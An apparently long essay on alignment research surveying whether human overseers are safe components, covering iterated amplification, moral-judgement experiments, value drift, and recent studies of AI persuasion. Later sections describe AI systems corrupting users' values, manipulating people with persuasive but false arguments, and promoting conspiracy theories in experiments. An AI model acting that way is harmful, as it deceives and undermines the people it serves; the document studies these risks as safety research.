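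Very clever and very rich people provide some loose evidence about whether ability and resources improve judgement. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai claims that long-term strategic competence practically doesn't exist among humans, even the smartest. He says that, with very few exceptions, billionaires spend or give away their money haphazardly, and philosophers don't bother to think about what AI will do to philosophy in the long run. When he was young, he expected to find university departments full of geniuses planning how humanity could safely get through the arrival of superintelligence, but there are none.

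That fits Zhu's view that being clever or powerful doesn't give people the right priorities. But it also gives the critic some support, because someone who spends a fortune haphazardly is not usually trying to run the world, and an amplified person who wasted their power might leave most of humanity's arguments going on much as before. Billionaires also face laws, rivals and newspapers, so their behavior is weak evidence about how people without those constraints would act.

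### Would a warning help?

One commenter thought the number of safe people would depend heavily on how the amplification was done, including whether the person had heard a five-minute lecture on value lock-in, the danger of fixing society's values permanently. It would also matter which options were easiest to see. If the person had a control panel for the universe, one button might show them what they would think if they reflected more, and why other people hold the opinions they do, while another might turn everything into the person's favourite thing.

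Zhu didn't expect the lecture to do much, pointing out that people had already tried giving five-minute lectures on the dangers of building superintelligence. He also thought that most people who chose the button for reflection would get stuck without realising it.

The comparison with superintelligence lectures is weaker than it seems. An AI developer who takes the warning seriously may still go ahead because a competitor will otherwise get there first. An amplified person has no such competitor, so they can heed the warning.

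Christiano gave a more general reason for optimism in an exchange with Zhu about AI systems (*All of zhukeepa's Comments + Replies*). Zhu had said that even a well-intentioned AI would by default make some disastrous mistake. Christiano answered that an AI could avoid most such mistakes with simple arguments about irreversibility and the use of resources. He argued that working out which binding agreements are good might take incredible sophistication, but it takes little philosophical competence to notice that an agreement constraining all your future behaviour is a big deal. He said Zhu seemed to be imagining an AI that was very smart in some ways and "implausibly dumb in others".

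If this is true of people as well, a short warning could help a lot, because it only has to get the listener to stop before a recognisable kind of decision. But in the same exchange Christiano mentioned a kind that might go unrecognised, "mindcrime", which means mistreating conscious minds inside a computer simulation. A person could do this on a massive scale while believing they were just running a program. A lecturer can warn only about dangers that somebody has thought of, so the warning should work better for treaties and wars than for moral problems nobody has noticed yet.

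### Safe for whom?

The commenter who said 90% of adults was counting people who would be good at achieving their goals, not people who would be safe for everyone else. The commenter added that those goals might include "authoritarian regime forever". Zhu said that most people would cause a catastrophe for humanity by achieving what they currently take to be their goals, and gave permanent authoritarian rule as an example. The commenter agreed that such a regime would be pretty catastrophic. The estimate also assumed that the button made people more intelligent, and the commenter was much less optimistic about one that only made them think faster.

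The commenter didn't expect amplified people to keep their current goals anyway. They would think and learn more and eventually settle on different goals, which might or might not be good for humanity. If they weren't, the result could be a catastrophe for humanity, though not for the amplified person.

Zhu disagreed, arguing that the result might be a catastrophe even for the amplified person, though it wouldn't look like one to them. The values they would hold on reflection might be much like everyone else's, and they might never reach those values.

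Zhu and the commenter meant different things by "values on reflection". Under Zhu's standard, a person has to clear out all their epistemic pits and then think for a long time, explicitly to find out what they value. The commenter meant something looser but wasn't sure exactly what. Most people might meet a loose standard if they thought for long enough, but hardly anyone may meet Zhu's, especially if the great majority of people wrongly think they know how to find out what their values are, as a participant in a separate debate about amplification suspected.

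This means that a single number mixes two quantities. Let r be the share of people who would reach their own values on reflection, and g the share of those people whose values would be good for everyone else. Ignoring anyone who does good by accident:

safe share = r × g

Suppose one person thinks r is 90% and g is 1%, while another thinks r is 1% and g is 90%. Both will say that 0.9% of people are safe, but they will disagree about why and about what to do. On the first view, teaching people to reason better won't help much, because they would just become better at getting what they want, so the sensible response is to keep anyone from having so much power. On the second view, people mostly want good things and need help finding out what those are, so research on good reasoning could make a great difference.

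Zhu seems closer to the second of these people, since he thinks bad values often result from bad reasoning. The commenter was confident about r but undecided about g.

### What the number means for research

A LessWrong user who posts as corrigible commenter doubted that the number was a crux for AI, because people's guesses about amplified humans depend on their picture of human psychology, which may not describe an AI. The user suggested that the crux was instead how much of alignment an algorithm can learn and how much researchers have to work out by hand and understand deeply. People who expect algorithms to learn much of it will favor schemes such as iterated amplification, while pessimists will prefer agent foundations. The user wasn't sure who was right.

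This looks like the better question. A researcher could accept that 76 million people would be safe and still fear that training will produce something unlike any of them. A low number would not by itself rule out iterated amplification, because the scheme doesn't give one overseer control of the world. The critic's test can be adapted to ask whether the AI would leave people at least as able to argue, learn and change their minds as they are today, rather than whether the overseers are wise enough to rule. The test is harder to pass if one user gets far more powerful assistants than everyone else, which would bring back something close to the button.

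For theory-based research, Zhu's number mainly affects how valuable success would be. He thought that if researchers learned how to avoid epistemic pits reliably and built that ability into an aligned AI, the AI could help humanity out of its existing pits fairly quickly. Otherwise, people might stay in them for an unacceptably long time. With enough progress, he might be comfortable amplifying the most competent person alive, although he might also decide against amplifying anyone with a biological brain.

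But a shortage of safe people doesn't make the theory easier to find. The years spent looking for the theory are also dangerous if Zhu is right that the status quo is worse than giving power to the 100th person.

The number matters most directly for the plan to leave philosophy to copied human minds, which Dai reports in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, because someone would have to choose whom to copy. A careful developer could probably find several suitable people among its own staff and their acquaintances if tens of millions exist, but it may never have heard of any of them if there are fewer than 100.

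## The claim that humans are themselves unsafe components

Zhu's argument concerns a button that gives one person enormous power, so it leaves open whether ordinary people are safe enough in ordinary jobs, such as answering short questions for an AI company. Wei Dai thought they were not. In two posts, which the index page *Human-AI Safety* dates to 13 and 16 December 2018, he argued that many known problems with AI systems probably have counterparts in people. Issawiki's *Human safety problem* defines the term as such a counterpart.

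Dai was objecting to a pattern of argument that resembles mathematical induction. For iterated amplification it would go like this:

1. The human, H, is safe.
2. If the current AI is safe, then H working with copies of it is safe, and so is the next AI, which learns to imitate them.
3. So every AI in the series is safe.

Much of the technical debate is about the second line, for instance whether distillation keeps an AI aligned, but Dai objects to the first. If H is unsafe in some situations, this argument can show at most that the AI is about as safe as H.

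He thought AI designers had an obligation regarding human safety problems, because some designs may make those problems worse than others would. He thought they also had an opportunity, since AI could support the safety mechanisms people already have, such as moral and philosophical reflection, or power could pass from people, who are probably unsafe, to AIs built from scratch to be safe.

### Two machine failures and their human counterparts

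Distributional shift occurs when a system faces situations unlike those it learned in. Issawiki's example is a cleaning robot that learned its job in a factory and may behave dangerously in an office. The human counterpart is a person in a situation their experience hasn't prepared them for. It might also be everyone alive today, since human instincts evolved in a world without cities or computers. Issawiki also compares reward hacking, where a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted, to drug addiction. That comparison comes from a table that its author calls "probably a dumb idea", but the idea is reasonable.

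Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has chosen to make a system go wrong. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes them as specially prepared data that looks ordinary to people but that a machine-learning model interprets in a radically different way. For example, a model might classify a photo that is obviously of a bird as something else.

Neural networks have this weakness because their output changes smoothly with their input, which is also what makes them trainable. An attacker can therefore calculate which way to nudge each pixel to lower the score for "bird". In a simple model where the effects add up, 10,000 nudges that each lower the score by 0.001 will lower it by 10, even though no single pixel looks different.

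Nobody can do this calculation on a person, but there are slower ways to search, such as trying out a hundred slogans and keeping the one that works. Dai suggested that many ineffective charities might in effect be adversarial examples for the part of the brain that judges how much good our actions do. He also expected that explicit reasoning has adversarial examples of its own, in the form of arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. (How AI might produce these, and corrupt people's values with them, is a large subject in itself.)

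### A small region of good sense

Dai claimed more than that people sometimes fail. He had previously thought that humans probably have something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning led him to think instead that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs, with a lot of bad behaviour around it.

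Some made-up numbers show how this could be true even though most people seem fairly sensible. Suppose a situation has 50 features, human judgement can cope with 90% of the possible range of each, and it works only if all 50 are within range. The share of possible situations that people can handle is then

0.9^50 ≈ 0.5%

Everyday life keeps nearly all the features in range, so people would look reliable almost all the time. Both pictures predict this good record, so we can't use it to decide between them. Their predictions differ when the world changes quickly or when somebody looks for the bad inputs.

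Dai's test case is a computer game. You are playing it on a very powerful machine at some point in the future, and you discover that it has accidentally evolved a species of artificial creatures that seem to be sentient. He asked whether you would trust your gut to answer questions such as these:

- Is it all right to shut the game down?
- Is it all right if you save it first? What if you save it but never plan to resume it?
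- If you can't save it, but you could recreate the creatures from a random seed, may you shut it down without ever doing so?
- What if plenty of other copies of the game, with the same creatures in them, are running elsewhere in the galaxy?
- Do you have to prevent the creatures' suffering, or even give them happier lives than they would naturally have?

Always leaving the game on isn't a safe policy, because if shutting it down is fine, keeping it running could waste a lot of resources that might have created more value elsewhere.

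One commenter tried to answer with an idea from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who sees the great wrong as irreversibly destroying something unique, such as knowledge and experience that the rest of society can't replace. By that standard, it is wrong to shut down an unsaved game but fine to shut down a saved one if there is some chance of resuming it, and identical copies are expendable if the resources are needed.

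Dai replied with a smaller universe of two isolated computers, each containing one creature. One creature can press a button that blows up the other computer and earns it a small reward. It never had access to the other's knowledge, so it loses nothing irreplaceable by pressing the button, and the theory seems to permit this. In a second version, the creature can observe the other one, which is suffering terribly with no end in sight, and under the theory it should preserve the sufferer as a source of information. The commenter answered that the theory was only meant to fit a variety of real-life situations. That is a fair defence, but it is also more or less Dai's point about human moral judgement. Dai's tentative answer depended on whether the creatures would have more good experiences than bad ones, and he said he was really unsure.

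The game is a well-chosen case because ordinary feelings about killing are based on the assumption that death is permanent and that there is only one of each person. But it doesn't fully support the strong claim, because people can be puzzled by a strange question without behaving badly. Someone who says "I have no idea, leave it running while I think" is acting sensibly, and the delay only uses some electricity. Dai's argument requires that people go wrong in such cases without realising that they don't know how to judge them.

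### What the comparison adds

Christiano asked what the analogy added to the fact that people behave badly on some inputs, judged by what they would endorse on reflection. He accepted that fact, and agreed that deliberating correctly is hard, and much harder than manipulating someone's values. But he had not emphasised the parallel because he thought the details of the problem and the available solutions were quite different from those for security holes in machine-learning systems. He described his remaining disagreement with Dai as mild and quantitative.

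Dai answered that we can use the analogy to judge how much to distrust people. A few flaws in human reasoning would need only a few fixes. But if people show good sense only in a small range of situations, any plan that takes them outside that range is at risk, and the problem is harder to solve or avoid.

Christiano seems right that the solutions differ, since an engineer can retrain an image classifier overnight on a million of its own mistakes but can't do that to a human overseer. But the parallel is closer in iterated amplification than he allowed, because H′, the model that predicts H's answers and replaces H for much of the training, is itself a machine-learning system. It could copy H's blind spots and add some of its own, so H′ might accept a wrong answer that would never fool H.

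One participant said that people had already discussed many of these problems under other names, but thought it would be productive to go through the list of known machine failures and check which ones apply to humans.

Dai was puzzled that he seemed to be the first to publicise such an obvious parallel, and that researchers mostly didn't respond to it. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, told him that silence was a weak sign of agreement, since people who agree with a post tend to say nothing. Shah also made a point that bears directly on the gap in the game example.

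### Whether reasoning can tell that it is out of its depth

Shah thought the analogy was weaker than it looked because people have explicit reasoning (system 2) as well as quick intuition (system 1). A person often knows what they know and should be able to detect when they face something like an adversarial example, whereas an image classifier has no separate faculty for noticing that a picture is odd. Shah expected quick value judgements to be "horribly wrong" anywhere outside current environments, but he wasn't convinced that the same was true of careful reasoning.

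Dai granted that explicit reasoning might eventually arrive at correct judgements, given enough time and friendly people to talk to. But he said it can be wrong very often in the short or even medium run, and that perhaps only a small fraction of people, those especially good at it, would ever get there. Shah agreed on balance. His best point was that machine-learning models fail on inputs very close to the ones they were trained on, whereas human reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the one in which it evolved.

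This is a serious objection to the idea of a small region. People can do orbital mechanics, even though nothing in the lives of early humans prepared them for it. But most of the impressive examples come from subjects where failures reveal mistakes. If a rocket built on bad reasoning explodes, the engineers can try again. If deleting the creatures in the game was a terrible thing to do, no such failure would reveal the mistake. So Shah's argument is good evidence that people can reason about unfamiliar facts, but much weaker evidence that they can reason about unfamiliar moral questions.

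### Whether values can be wrong by their own lights

Another commenter questioned whether the idea made sense. When an image classifier calls a bird a frog, it is wrong because the picture shows a bird. But if we want AI to serve someone's values, those values are the standard, so it's hard to see how they could be wrong. They might fail to match an objective morality, if there is one, but then AI should presumably follow that morality rather than anybody's values.

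The commenter also doubted that values become random in strange situations. They expected to be indifferent between two completely alien outcomes. If somebody then persuaded them to prefer one, the reason would probably be that they had learned something about the outcomes, not that their values had changed.

Dai had no formal answer. His intuition was that value functions make sense only in a small region and behave randomly outside it, and that it would be a mistake to treat the random part as what someone really wants. Values you learned as a child about familiar situations, or that have a deep philosophical justification, seem less arbitrary and more your own than a preference caused by a cosmic ray hitting your brain. Dai thought randomly extrapolated values were closer to the cosmic-ray kind.

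Later in the exchange, he suggested instead that values apply to our mental models of the world and not directly to the world itself, so we can't evaluate a situation that is too alien for us to model. This concedes part of the commenter's point, because the fault may then lie in people's understanding rather than in their values. But it doesn't make anyone safer, since someone who feels indifferent about the creatures because they can't picture their lives will still switch the game off when the electricity bill arrives.

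Another commenter posed a dilemma that overlooks how long people can take to recognise their mistakes. If our values misfire in some situations and we can never find out, the commenter argued, the problem is hopeless. If we can identify those situations, our complete values are immune, and an AI that modelled us accurately would be immune too. But people often can't see a mistake when they make it and recognise it only years later. An overseer whose answer is about to become training data needs to recognise the mistake immediately.

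### Gut feeling and reflection as checks on each other

Dai listed moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms. A commenter disagreed, saying that reflection is the dangerous part and low-level instincts are the safety check. For example, a grand theory of society may lead someone to conclude that they should kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, even though they feel instinctively that killing so many people is wrong.

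This point clearly has some merit. Dai agreed that reflection goes wrong pretty often, but replied with the computer game, where intuition has had no relevant training. He then suggested using intuition and reflection to check each other. In the golden-age case, intuition helps a person find an error in the theory. In the game, a person can at least work out that their intuition was formed in a world where nobody could restore the dead from a saved file. The confusion people feel when intuition and reflection disagree is a useful warning.

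Dai saw several ways for this to fail:

- Both systems can be wrong in the same direction. Someone who wants a conclusion to be true will often find that it feels right and that they can also think of excellent arguments for it.
- One system can be so confident that it overrides the other. A committed believer in the golden age may treat their own horror as weakness.
- The warning doesn't come with instructions. It isn't clear what the safe course is when we are confused about our values, and the game shows that doing nothing can also be a mistake.

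He thought the mechanism often protects people from exploitation by other people, but suggested that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults might be cases where it failed. He did not expect it to work against anything that searched much harder for ways around it.

### Experiments on moral philosophers

Dai later wrote that he would love to see empirical evidence of how serious human safety problems are. Experiments on professional philosophers provide some. They help test Shah's hope that training the people who supervise the AI might solve these problems, because philosophers have had far more training in moral reasoning than most companies would give their staff.

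Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave philosophers, other academics and non-academics hypothetical moral cases in varying order, including two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, you can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, you can save the five only by pushing somebody into the trolley's path. People were more likely to treat the two acts as morally equivalent if they saw the footbridge version first. The order affected philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's.

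The order of the cases also affected which general principles the philosophers went on to endorse, including the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to cause the same harm as a side effect. This is more worrying, because people reflecting on a stray intuition would normally use principles to correct it. If they choose their principles to fit the verdicts they have just given, those principles aren't an independent check. Order affected the philosophers' views on double effect and on moral luck (whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home safely), but not on the difference between acts and omissions. Among non-philosophers, order affected only views on acts and omissions, of these three.

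In a follow-up study, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) looked for a benefit from expertise under conditions that favoured finding one. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Of the philosophers, 94% had doctorates, 104 were professors specialising in ethics, and another 167 were professors who counted ethics as an area of competence.

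Each participant rated two trolley-type cases in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). They then answered two questions of a kind that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous. In one, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Programme A saves 200 of them for certain, while programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. The expected number of survivors is the same:

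1/4 × 800 = 200

Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of how many people would die. People generally prefer the certain option when the question is about saving lives and the gamble when it is about deaths, although only the wording has changed.

Half of the participants also received instructions to reflect. They had to wait at least 15 seconds after reading each case before answering, and were asked to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to "different ways of describing the case". The last instruction came close to describing how the experiment tried to bias their answers.

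Order and wording substantially affected the philosophers' judgments, no less than they affected the comparison group's, and the enforced reflection did not reduce these effects. The effects were also no smaller among participants who already knew the trolley problem or the research on wording, who said they had held a stable opinion before the study, or who claimed expertise on these specific questions.

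Fifteen seconds allows little reflection, and an ethicist who spends years on a book about such cases is doing something rather different. Short reflection time is a weaker explanation for the result among people with stable opinions, since many of them had presumably thought about the cases long before. However, thoughtful people disagree about these dilemmas, and moving somewhat on a seven-point scale is much less serious than endorsing an atrocity. The experiments show that trained moral judgement is unstable on dilemmas philosophers know well, but they don't show how it holds up in very unfamiliar situations, which Dai's strong claim is about.

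Training does seem to help with other kinds of reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier work in which philosophers did unusually well on short maths problems with a tempting wrong answer, and in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments better than comparison groups did. They also cite a study in which intelligence analysts were more prone to the wording effect than college students.

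Later evidence is slightly more favourable to the experts. In a large online study, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*) tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases in moral intuitions. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, but the ethicists had a slight advantage over laypeople in some cases. Horvath and Wiegmann concluded that this was not enough to support the usual defence of philosophers' intuitions, that experts are unlikely to be swayed by irrelevant factors.

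Training overseers therefore looks worth doing but is unlikely to be enough. Christiano wrote that most of the overseers' safety problems clearly can't be removed, so the scheme has to use people in a way that is robust to the ones that remain.

The experiments suggest that H's final answer in amplification may also depend on which reply came first. A developer could check for this by running the same question several times, with the sub-questions reordered or reworded, and seeing whether the answer changes. That would expose the instability, though it wouldn't reveal which answer was right.

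### Evolution and the errors everyone might share

Some philosophers think that human evolution, which we can't vary as easily as the order of two questions, gives us reason to doubt our values even in familiar situations. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the argument with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody once gave you a pill designed to make you believe this. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any good reason to hold it, because the process that produced it had nothing to do with where baobabs grow.

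Evolutionary debunking arguments rest on the premises that natural selection significantly shaped our values and that it favours whatever helps organisms reproduce, whether or not it is morally true. If both premises hold, our values are unjustified.

Local versions of the argument challenge particular values, such as egoism, the wish for retribution, or the tendency to favour our own species. Global versions challenge all human values. Dale and Saad consider an ambitious version in which human values are "deeply, universally, and irremediably mistaken". If that were so, nobody could make even a reasonable guess about which values to give an AI. Telling the AI to follow whichever moral theory is true wouldn't help, because choosing to do so is itself a value judgement that the argument debunks.

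They don't endorse this version. They call the standing of such arguments extremely controversial, and think the global ones are arguably the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to throw out a large part of what we believe. One way out is to hold that moral facts depend on our attitudes, as facts about etiquette do, which nobody thinks evolution has debunked. People who hold this view have much less to fear from debunking. It is close to the view of the commenter who treats a person's values as themselves the standard.

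The local arguments are harder to dismiss, and one of them applies to the computer game. Dale and Saad point out that debunking our pro-human beliefs about moral status could leave a gap in our views about how much AIs matter compared with people. Someone deciding whether to delete a species of artificial creatures would rely on those beliefs.

Under distributional shift, a value works in familiar situations but fails in strange ones, so keeping the overseer's work familiar might prevent the failure. Debunking raises a different problem, that natural selection may have produced a wrong value from the start. If it did, no working conditions will fix the value, and a different overseer won't help much either, since the replacement has the same evolutionary history.

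### Why more copies don't remove a shared error

Reliability amplification, the plan to turn unreliable copies into a reliable group, depends on the copies making different mistakes. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions and gets 10% of them wrong. If three copies vote, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

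Voting cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8% if the copies' errors are independent. But it doesn't help if the errors come from something all the copies share, such as a false belief or an evolved prejudice, because every copy then gives the same wrong answer on one question in ten. Most real cases probably lie in between. The middle row assumes that all the copies go wrong together on 5% of questions and that their other errors are independent.

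| Source of the 10% error rate | One copy | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors only | 10% | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| Half shared, half independent | 10% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Shared errors only | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Adding copies can't reduce the error rate below the rate of errors they all share. Shah described a similar problem in machine learning to Dai, based on conversations with other researchers: an adversarial example that fools one deep-learning model tends to fool models with different architectures too, so combining several models mostly doesn't help.

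Which errors the copies share depends on how the developer sets up the system. If different copies see the sub-questions in different orders, mistakes due to order will partly cancel out. But if every copy sees a question framed in terms of deaths rather than lives saved, their answers will all be biased in the same direction. Copies of one person also share that person's politics and upbringing, so it would help to train on several people who disagree with each other. The remaining errors would be those nearly all humans make.

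These errors are also the hardest to notice. If three copies err independently and give the same answer, the chance that they are all wrong is about 1 in 730. If they share all their errors, they always agree, and the chance is still 1 in 10. An overseer who sees three matching answers can't tell from the answers alone whether the copies' errors are independent or shared.

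## Corruption of values by new situations, persuasion and power

People already have shared errors like these when they start working with an AI. Their values can also change afterwards, and the AI may be the cause.

### Drift and corruption

Value drift is any gradual change in what someone values, whether or not they would endorse it. For example, a person might live for their career at 25 and for their grandchildren at 70, and few people would consider that harmful. Value corruption is a change that the person would have rejected if they had reflected well beforehand. It can happen quickly or gradually, and when it is gradual it is also drift.

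Most of the difficulty is in the word "well". We can't ask people afterwards, because they will answer with their new values. One participant in the 2018 discussion of Dai's posts imagined everyone permanently taking recreational drugs with no side effects, and thought it unlikely that anyone would then check whether this was what they had wanted. Asking people beforehand doesn't work either. A slaveholder in 1800 might have been disgusted to hear that he would one day treat his slaves as equals, but we don't want to call that change corruption. So the definition depends on what the earlier person would have thought after good reflection, and people who disagree about good reflection will disagree about which changes are corrupt. For example, when someone loses their faith, a religious friend may think bad company has corrupted them, while they see it as growing up.

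You might also endorse each of a hundred small changes to your values as it happens, even though you would have rejected their combined result at the start. One commenter compared human values in a society full of AIs to a random walk in a space with very many dimensions. In such a walk, n steps of equal length leave you about √n steps from where you began, so 10,000 small changes would take you about 100 steps away. You would almost never wander back, because there are so many directions to move in.

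Real changes in values aren't random, since people argue, remember and have regrets. Christiano expects a corrigible AI to help them correct their course. But to leave people's values alone, an AI would have to know what those values would have become without it, which gets harder the longer people and AIs live together.

### How a well-meaning AI could corrupt its user

In December 2018, Dai described four ways an AI could corrupt people's values while sincerely trying to help them. They follow from his comparison between human judgement and machine-learning systems.

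The AI could give people power so quickly, or put them in situations so new, that their moral development can't keep up. A user who gains the ability to copy minds may have to decide within days whether the copies can vote. A rushed answer is at first only a mistake, but it could later change the user's values, because people tend to bring their principles into line with what they have already decided. Philosophers studied by Schwitzgebel and Cushman did this after judging trolley cases in a particular order.

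AI could also offer options that parts of human motivation can't resist. Dai's examples are more addictive versions of video games and social media. One commenter pictured almost everybody spending their lives in addictive virtual reality, but doubted that people were neglecting this danger. Addiction corrupts values in the strict sense only when the addict no longer wants to stop, because until then they have lost control of their behaviour but kept their values.

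A less obvious danger comes from the AI's attempts to find out what its user likes best. If you ask for the best possible holiday, or the best possible society, the AI has to search a huge number of options for the one you would rate highest. Someone looking for errors in your judgement would search in the same way. Suppose your ratings are sensible except for one option in 10,000, which you wildly overrate. If the AI examines n options and offers you your favourite, the chance that the favourite is one of these mistakes is

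1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n

That comes to 0.1% for ten options, 9.5% for 1,000 and 99.995% for 100,000, even though your judgement is equally good each time. The AI could protect you by searching less, or by picking at random from the many options you consider good, but then it would usually miss the best one too.

Dai still worried that an AI could produce moral or philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, quite possibly at the user's request.

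Dai acknowledged that some of this would happen without AI, because people invent new addictions. He expected AI to make it worse by speeding up such inventions more than it speeds up people's understanding of how to handle them.

One commenter asked why an aligned AI wouldn't avoid corrupting people's values. The commenter argued that if you think such corruption is wrong, an AI that shares your values will think so too, and that a superintelligence would hardly overlook a danger that Dai had noticed. Dai answered that other people may worry about corruption less than he does, or may never have thought of it, and that under some alignment schemes their AIs would be no more careful about it than they are.

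Even an AI working for someone as worried about value corruption as Dai will meet choices it can't settle by itself, and it may not know how to ask its user about them without influencing the answer. If it is too cautious, it will be paralysed or settle for poor options that seem safe, but if it isn't cautious enough, it may corrupt its user's values while trying hard not to.

The commenter saw this as a gap in the AI's knowledge, which the AI could handle by weighing what it would learn from waiting against the harm of delay. That is sensible when delay does little harm, but it doesn't address how the conversation itself affects the person's views. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) studied people who talked aloud with an AI and measured their opinions on a scale from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). Compared with a control group, people whose AI argued for "too far" moved up by 0.38 points.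 People whose AI wasn't supposed to steer them moved down by 0.37. They may have learned something useful or just thought harder, so the shift isn't necessarily corruption. Still, an AI can't assume that it has no effect on people's views just because it isn't trying to change them.

### Why attack may be easier than defence

Dai also worried about AIs that corrupt people on purpose. He expected a world with many AIs, some unaligned and others aligned with different owners. Each owner could gain by using an AI to change other people's values in a convenient direction, even if those people lost more than the owner gained.

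An attacker has a clear objective. They can check whether the target has adopted the new values or started doing things that benefit the attacker, and an AI can learn from the results. A defender has to teach an AI to tell manipulation from useful information and honest discussion, and Dai didn't see how anyone would do that.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. Simon adds that people often confuse the two. This definition deals well with outright lies, but it is less useful for a one-sided set of true facts, or for a fair argument that reaches someone when they are especially lonely.

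The intention behind a message may not be a reliable sign either. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied how conversations with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. When the AI had no instruction to persuade and only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, belief fell by 11.6 points, with no detectable difference from the drop when the AI was trying to persuade. Telling people that the AI would try to change their minds didn't detectably weaken the effect. A filter that looked for persuasive intent would therefore miss messages that change beliefs about as much without it.

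People who are morally uncertain need some of the messages that might change their minds, so blocking them all would cut off their moral development. Dai thought this would give an advantage to people with simple, fixed values. Somebody who cares only about the glory of their god, and is sure of it, can tell their AI to block every such message.

Suppose 1,000 messages would each change your mind, 900 by giving you good reasons and 100 by manipulating you. If your filter classifies 90% of each kind correctly, it blocks 90 good messages and 90 manipulative ones, and lets 10 manipulative ones through. A person with fixed values blocks all 1,000 and loses nothing by their own standards.

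That advantage has limits, because facts change minds too. A ruler who blocks every unsettling message may not learn that the harvest has failed. To get the full benefit, the ruler needs a filter that blocks moral arguments but lets in information, which is close to the distinction that defenders don't know how to draw.

(Dai didn't rule out joining in. He said he might be willing to manipulate someone whose values were very likely wrong, especially if they were trying to do the same to him. His opponents presumably feel the same way about him.)

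One commenter saw this as part of a more general problem, that competing superintelligent AIs could do bad things even if each is aligned with somebody. The commenter asked why corrupted values deserved more attention than an arms race, and thought it more important to avoid such a contest altogether. Dai agreed that AIs might solve the general problem by becoming very good at cooperating, perhaps by merging in a way each side could verify. But he expected the terms of a merger to reflect how strong each side was beforehand, and people with complex values and moral doubts would negotiate from the weaker position.

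### How persuasive AI systems are now

Dai had no experimental evidence in 2018. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders across four experiments and 18,978 conversations.

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a person trying to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included ordinary people, roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a tournament, and 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later experiments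 added professional canvassers from a fundraising firm and brought back 43 of the debaters after coaching that included practice against the AI.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
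| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won largely because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants were also very bad at spotting falsehoods, since their feeling that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

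This makes Dai's fear of wrong but persuasive arguments more plausible, at least for arguments about facts. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested it more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. The AIs could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage. People reported more trust in AI after it argued for the conspiracy.

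Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and a later correction reversed the effect on people who had heard its false arguments. But an attacker won't give the model that instruction, and it is hard to see how to correct a bad argument about what matters in life.

People may also be less guarded with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote the replies in both cases. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded as a result. They tended to think an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

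This is a problem for Shah's hope that people who reason carefully will notice when something is wrong, because they first have to start reasoning carefully. A short lesson might help them do so. According to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a brief intervention gives people some protection.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. An attacker who measures success at the end of a conversation will therefore greatly overestimate the lasting effect, and waiting for a reliable measurement slows learning. This weakens Dai's claim that manipulation is easy to measure. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab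 settings*, thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities substantially less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

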